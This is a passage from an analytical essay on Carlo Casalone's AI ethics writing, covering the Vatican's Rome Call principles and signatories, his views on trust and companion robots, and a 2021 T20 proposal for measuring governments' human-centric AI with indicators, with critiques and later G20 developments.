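- **Education:** Young people should have equal access to the new technology, and adults at risk of being left behind should be able to keep learning.
- **Rights:** Governments should turn the principles into effective regulation, and developers should consider ethics from the start of the design.

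Six principles follow. Casalone's summary differs in places from the shorter version on the Rome Call's *The Call* page.

| Principle | Casalone's summary (2020) | Short version on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, as a rule, be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems |
| Inclusion | AI should meet everyone's needs and help each person to develop | Systems must not discriminate, because every human being has equal dignity |
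| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | People must not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create bias |
| Reliability | Systems must work dependably | Systems must work dependably |
| Security and privacy | Systems must protect users and their privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

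The wording matters most for responsibility. A company could act "responsibly and openly" and still leave an injured patient with no one to hold accountable. The short version rules this out, so it better addresses Casalone's concern about scattered responsibility. It also sets a much higher standard for transparency, since a system that specialists can explain may still confuse everyone else.

Paglia signed for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft and John Kelly III for IBM. The other first signatories were Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended and expressed the European institutions' interest, but Casalone does not list him as a signatory.

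### A call without an enforcer

Casalone acknowledges that the Call is not a treaty, an agreement or even a joint declaration. Nobody owns the text, and no signatory supervises the others or makes them comply. He compares the signatories to the faces of a polyhedron, all on the same level. They need not meet every recommendation when they sign, but they publicly accept the responsibility to work towards them, even if this requires sacrifices.

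A company can make such a promise, enjoy the Vatican's good name and carry on as before, because nobody has the task of checking its products or declaring that it has broken its word. The principles were also far from unique. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) noted on the day of the launch that countries, companies and universities had issued their own lists. Smith told the newspaper that the Call's principles were "a real framework for the future", but several are so general that few companies would admit to opposing them.

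Supporters can reply that the Call was meant to start a larger movement. In his launch speech, on the Rome Call's *Speeches* page, Paglia said the aim was for this movement to draw in public institutions, charities and industry. Casalone thought it notable that big American companies had accepted principles so close to those of the European Union. Supporters can also leave enforcement to the law, since the Call includes a request for regulation. This is a fair defence of signing the Call as a first step, but it is not evidence that signatories behave differently. A company could sign and still lobby against the laws that would make the Call's principles enforceable.

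Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to promote the Rome Call and related research, according to a Vatican (2024) press release. Cisco joined the Call in April 2024. That July, representatives of eleven world religions met in Hiroshima, where the Call gained sixteen new signatories. The chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025.

Salesforce, which sells business software, signed the Rome Call on 27 October 2025. In the announcement, Rome Call (2025), Salesforce's legal chief, Sabastian Niles, promised ethical AI "at every stage of development, deployment, and application" and cited the company's AI agents as an example of trusted innovation. He did not name anything Salesforce would change. The announcement lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier technology signatories, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models.

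Smaller bodies continue to join the Rome Call. The newest entries on its *Civil society* page, from 29 January 2026, are the Roya Institute for Global Justice and a Shia Muslim organisation, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya. On 16 November 2026 the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace to cooperate on AI ethics, separate from the Rome Call.

### The overlap with Paglia's article

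Casalone's account of the Call is an unreliable guide to his personal views, because much of it also appears in an article by Paglia, published in an Italian education journal in early 2021. The two texts match almost word for word on the role of human rights, the three areas, the six principles and the signing ceremony, and their passages on Engineers Without Borders and on organisations to represent users are nearly identical. Paglia leaves himself out of the list of signatories, and adds that putting the principles into practice is not automatic and needs constant attention. His notes cite Casalone's commentary on the 2019 letter but not the 2020 article.

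Casalone published the shared passages first, but this does not prove that he wrote them. He worked in the Academy's central office, so he may have drafted material for its president, Paglia, or both men may have used a text that the office had prepared. The passages show what the Academy was saying about AI at the time. The argument that only humans can have moral intentions is better evidence of Casalone's own thinking, because Paglia makes a related point about language and the body in quite different words.

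### Trust and companion robots

In an interview with Otheo from 2024 or 2025, Casalone was asked how AI changes people. He pointed to a loss of trust, which he thinks few people notice. He says AI gives the impression that it can uncover every detail of a situation, so people may surrender blindly to it and distrust everything else, including one another and institutions.

He gives no example, but parents who track a teenager's phone would be one. They know where their child is without having to take the child's word for it, so the child has fewer chances to prove trustworthy. But checking can protect people whose trust others abuse. A patient has good reason to want a second opinion on a diagnosis, from a machine or from another doctor. Casalone's warning applies best to relationships in which being trusted is part of the benefit.

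His view of companion robots is milder than his 2020 article might suggest. On his working visit to Japan, he saw robots that talk with lonely old people. Christians naturally prefer human contact, he says, but the robots had an effect and the conversations were real. He notes that people also talk to their pets, and that parents put children in front of a television or tablet to get some time for themselves. He accepts the robots as long as they supplement human company rather than replace it.

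The comparison with television does little to recommend robots, since it describes a convenience for the parents more than a benefit to the child. A care home could likewise buy robots because they cost less than staff. In 2020 Casalone had described human relationships as reciprocal, with each person recognising the other as conscious and free. By his account a robot cannot do this, so a conversation with one may comfort an old person but still lack what Casalone values most in company. A question from Paglia's article would help to show when a robot has become a replacement for human care: can a patient still choose a human nurse, even if the robot is more efficient?

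### Newer Vatican teaching and larger risks

In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed in May 2026. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* page quotes Leo's statement that "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral", and his warning against letting an algorithm decide who is worthy when nobody bears responsibility for the judgement. Casalone had made both points in 2020, but so had Francis, and nothing suggests that Leo took them from Casalone.

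Casalone is not known to have commented on either document. He also does not discuss catastrophic risk, or people losing control of advanced AI, in the 2020 article or the Otheo interview. The dangers he describes there are manipulation, surveillance, inequality and the erosion of trust, all of which can arise even when people fully control the machines.

The Academy's part in Vatican work on AI may be shrinking. In SettimanaNews' *Intelligenza artificiale*, shortly before the encyclical appeared, Giovanni Tridente credits the Academy with bringing AI into Church debate early but thinks the language of algorethics is no longer enough. On 12 May 2026 Leo set up a commission on AI that spans several Vatican departments, with the department for human development leading it at first. Tridente sees this as a deliberate move to stop AI from belonging to any single institution, and to treat it as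 a matter of work, peace and poverty as well as bioethics.

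## The 2021 proposal to G20 governments

Nobody was responsible under the Rome Call for checking whether its signatories kept their commitments. In September 2021, Casalone and five co-authors proposed a way for governments, at least, to measure their own progress. They wrote the proposal for T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, the group of large economies that Italy chaired that year.

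Casalone's co-authors were the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford; Laura Palazzani, a philosopher of law and corresponding member of the Academy; Renzo Pegoraro, then the Academy's chancellor; Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics; and Roberto Villa of the Fondazione IBM Italia. All six signed the policy brief jointly, without specifying who wrote which parts.

### What "human-centric" means

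By 2021 governments had national AI strategies and companies had lists of principles, but people still disagreed about what human-centric AI meant in practice. Casalone and colleagues define it by a set of aims based on human rights. They write that AI systems should be transparent and their decisions explainable. Governments should use AI to reduce discrimination and measure whether it does. People in poorer countries, people with disabilities and minorities should have a say in planning and regulating AI. AI should also benefit future generations and not harm the environment. Engineers should study ethics, workers should be able to retrain, and the public should learn the basics of AI.

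The remaining aim is for people and machines to work together in ways that let people "maintain significant and meaningful control in terms of intervention, supervision, and responsibility", with the machine supporting them rather than replacing them. For example, with a program that looks for tumours in scans, a radiologist must be able to overrule it (intervention), someone must watch how well it performs across many patients (supervision), and a person or hospital must answer for a tumour it misses (responsibility).

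A radiologist with two minutes per scan may approve whatever the program suggests and still seem to be in control. The six partly foresee this when they argue that people need an explanation of a complex system's decisions to stay in control of it, but the radiologist would also need time to read that explanation.

They also want the law to rule out treating machines as individuals or moral agents, or giving them an "electronic personality". AI systems are things that can perform "without awareness". The idea of electronic personality came from a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. The Parliament had abandoned the idea by October 2020, when it stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

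Casalone had already argued that machines cannot be moral agents, but legal personality is a separate question. The law treats companies as persons although nobody thinks they are conscious, so a robot's lack of awareness is not enough to rule out legal personality. The better, practical reason for the ban is that blaming the robot could spare its makers from paying an injured patient, as it could with AI agents. Compulsory insurance could pay the patient without making the robot a person.

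### From a matrix to a roadmap

The method starts with a shared glossary, so that terms such as "transparency" mean the same thing in every country. Each government then fills in a three-dimensional matrix. One axis lists the aims, another the functions of the state, such as health care, welfare, the courts and schools, and the third is a scale of maturity. A country might be advanced on transparency in its schools but backward on fairness in its courts.

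A government finds its level using indicators, which can be numbers or descriptions. Casalone and colleagues want a body such as the G20 to choose these, so that results are comparable between countries. After the first round of measurement shows its present state, each government sets a target according to its own priorities and draws up a roadmap of actions, with deadlines and people responsible for them. It then repeats the measurements regularly to check its progress.

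Their example of a transparency indicator is "public sharing of the data used for the training of algorithms". A government that uses many algorithms but shares little of the training data has low maturity.

For example, a national health service might use 40 algorithms, have published the training data for 6 of them (15 percent), and aim for 60 percent within three years. These numbers are illustrative, as is the five-level scale, on which each level covers 20 percentage points.

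| Time | Training data published | Level | Action and who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 of 40 (15%) | 1 | The health ministry lists every algorithm in use |
| Year 1 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 | Hospitals publish data that they own and that contains no patient records |
| Year 2 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 3 | The purchasing office makes publication a condition of new contracts |
| Year 3 (target) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 | The ministry applies the condition when old contracts come up for renewal |

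Because every tool counts equally toward the percentage, the health service could reach this target without telling patients much. It might publish the data behind the 24 tools that book appointments and order supplies, and withhold the data behind the 16 that are used to diagnose illness or decide who is treated first.

Privacy is another difficulty. Suppose 12 of the 40 algorithms were trained on patient records that nobody can make safely anonymous. The health service could never exceed 28 of 40, or 70 percent, and would miss the top level for a good reason. A better indicator would be whether it publishes a description of the data, including which hospitals and years the records come from and which groups of patients are missing. A researcher could then see, for example, that a program for detecting skin cancer had been trained almost entirely on pale skin. The method allows descriptive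 indicators, so it could include this one.

### The recommendations and their fate

The brief ends with ten recommendations to governments, several of which repeat the aims. The others include endorsing the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and setting up independent ethics committees with members from several disciplines. The brief also recommends that governments set conditions on the uses of AI rather than on AI itself, and apply their rules to anyone who deploys AI in their country, including foreign companies.

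The proposal also recommends that the G20 itself create an agency called G20-AI. The agency would write the glossary, choose the indicators, set a timetable and find ways for more advanced countries to help the rest. It would also bring together representatives of the national ethics committees.

G20 leaders met in Rome the following month. In their declaration, they praised "trustworthy human-centered Artificial Intelligence" and promised to advance the G20's existing AI principles, as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022). There is no sign that the brief influenced this wording, though the two sound similar. The G20's research ministers had already supported a human-centred approach based on those principles in an August 2021 statement, available on the G20 Information Centre's website. The G20 took the principles from the OECD's and adopted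 them in 2019, so its members had in substance followed the OECD recommendation two years before the brief.

The nearest thing to the proposed agency so far has been a task force, which can write a report for a summit but is not a permanent body that measures countries every year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, the leaders welcomed the work of a task force on AI, data governance and innovation at their November 2025 summit in South Africa. They also reaffirmed the AI principles.

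The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and opposed the idea outright the following year. Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, while Canada wanted more weight on public trust and safety. Ministers ended their two-day meeting in North Carolina with a joint statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the agreed principles as a means to faster innovation, investment and growth.

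Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, called them the Carolina Principles. He said that adopting them did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). Countries could still share indicators while keeping different laws, but no member seems to be proposing this. As of early December 2026, the G20 has no AI agency, and so has none of the shared indicators the agency was meant to choose. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*).

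The recommendation on regulating uses has done better, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's intended purpose, and it covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. The six can take little credit for this either, because they cite the European Commission's proposal for the Act, published in April 2021.

### Who chooses the indicators

Under the proposal, the governments being assessed would also control the agency that decides how to measure their performance. They would have a strong incentive to prefer indicators they already do well on. Each government would also set its own target and could choose an easy one.

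In defence of the method, common indicators are harder to manipulate than twenty national sets, and the six want independent ethics committees and a wide range of groups involved in every decision about AI. That would help if the committees could publish their disagreements. It would do less for the poorer countries the six are concerned about, since most of them are not in the G20.

The choice of indicator matters most for fairness, because reasonable indicators can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 patients (the numbers are again illustrative), of whom 200 have a disease in group A and 100 in group B. If a screening program finds 80 percent of the sick people in both groups and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones, it treats the groups equally by that measure.

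In group A, however, it flags 160 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so two thirds of those it flags are ill. In group B it flags 80 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so fewer than half are ill. A flagged patient in group B is therefore more likely to undergo unnecessary further tests. Whoever picks the indicator decides whether the program counts as fair, and careful measurement can't settle that decision.

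Dignity is even harder to score. Casalone and his colleagues warn that AI puts it at risk, but do not use it as a heading for any of the axes. Hospital staff could explain every automated decision and still leave an elderly patient feeling that nobody had listened. Casalone himself judges end-of-life treatment by the particular patient's overall good, which a national average cannot measure.

Still, an indicator can measure some of the conditions that dignity needs, though not dignity itself. Such indicators are much more useful for finding failures than for certifying that a country has achieved justice. For example, a health ministry can calculate what percentage of patients were able to ask a person to review an automated refusal of treatment. If only 3 percent could, something is wrong, but even if 95 percent could, the ministry still has to ask patients how those reviews went.

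### Dangers that come before any use

There is a good case for regulating how AI is used. The same model can be used to tidy up a doctor's letters or to decide who gets a hospital bed, and only the second use calls for strict rules. Laws that single out a particular technology also tend to go out of date.

But some dangers arise before anyone deploys a model. A company may train it on medical records that patients never agreed to share. During testing, a model with internet access may break into someone else's computers, or thieves may copy the model. A rule that applies to "whoever deploys AI" in a country may not cover the company at this stage.

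The six could answer that they also recommend ethics monitoring throughout an algorithm's life cycle, and that their indicator on training data concerns a stage before deployment. A regulator could also count a company's own tests as a use. This narrows the gap, but the recommendation about legal rules still leaves out training, and an ethics committee without legal powers can only object to a dangerous test. EU legislators later dealt with part of the problem by adding duties for the makers of general-purpose models to the AI Act. The makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their customers plan to do with the models.

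### IBM's part in the proposal

Rossi co-chaired IBM's AI ethics board, and Villa ran its university programmes in Europe. Five of the six authors came from IBM or the Academy, which had signed the Rome Call together and were among its first signatories.

The brief's references and resources include eleven IBM pages and tools, and none from any other big technology company. One is about "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at risky uses of AI rather than at the technology itself. The six recommend the same approach. It suits a company that develops AI and sells it to others, because many of the duties then fall on the buyers. IBM also earns money from consulting, and a government that had to assess its present state, set a target and write a roadmap might well hire a consultant.

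The brief discloses both authors' IBM posts. The European Commission had also chosen to regulate AI mainly by use, and some of the recommendations, above all the publication of training data, would burden IBM. The conflict of interest therefore doesn't discredit the whole proposal, but it is a reason to seek independent support for the advice on regulation. That advice is weakest on training and testing, the stages for which developers are responsible.

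### Ethics by design

The six call their method "ethics by design", which means bringing ethical review into every stage of a technology, from research to use. Casalone had already used the term in *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale*, the 2020 article on the Rome Call.

The matrix instead measures how well a state has adopted AI, often after a company has finished designing it. It covers design mainly through ethics courses for engineers and the monitoring of algorithms over their life cycle. A health ministry could complete the matrix without meeting the people who built its software, unless it used its contracts to influence them.

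Casalone returned to the subject in 2024 with an article in the journal *Vita e Pensiero*. The Pontifical Gregorian University lists the article under a title that means "Sustainability and human development: the time for ethics by design". Judging by the title, he was applying the idea to development more broadly.

In *Peccato e virtù nell'età tecnologica*, an article on the moral theology of technology, Mattei (2025) argues that ethicists have concentrated on design and often neglected the "ethics of use". He writes that driving a car responsibly is just as important as building a safe one. Casalone's approach is less open to this criticism than most, because he includes individual and collective use among the stages to review, and the 2021 brief calls for public education about AI. Even so, most of the brief's indicators would describe systems and institutions. They could easily miss a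 radiologist who has stopped looking at the scans, even though the program is well designed, explains its results clearly and can be overruled.
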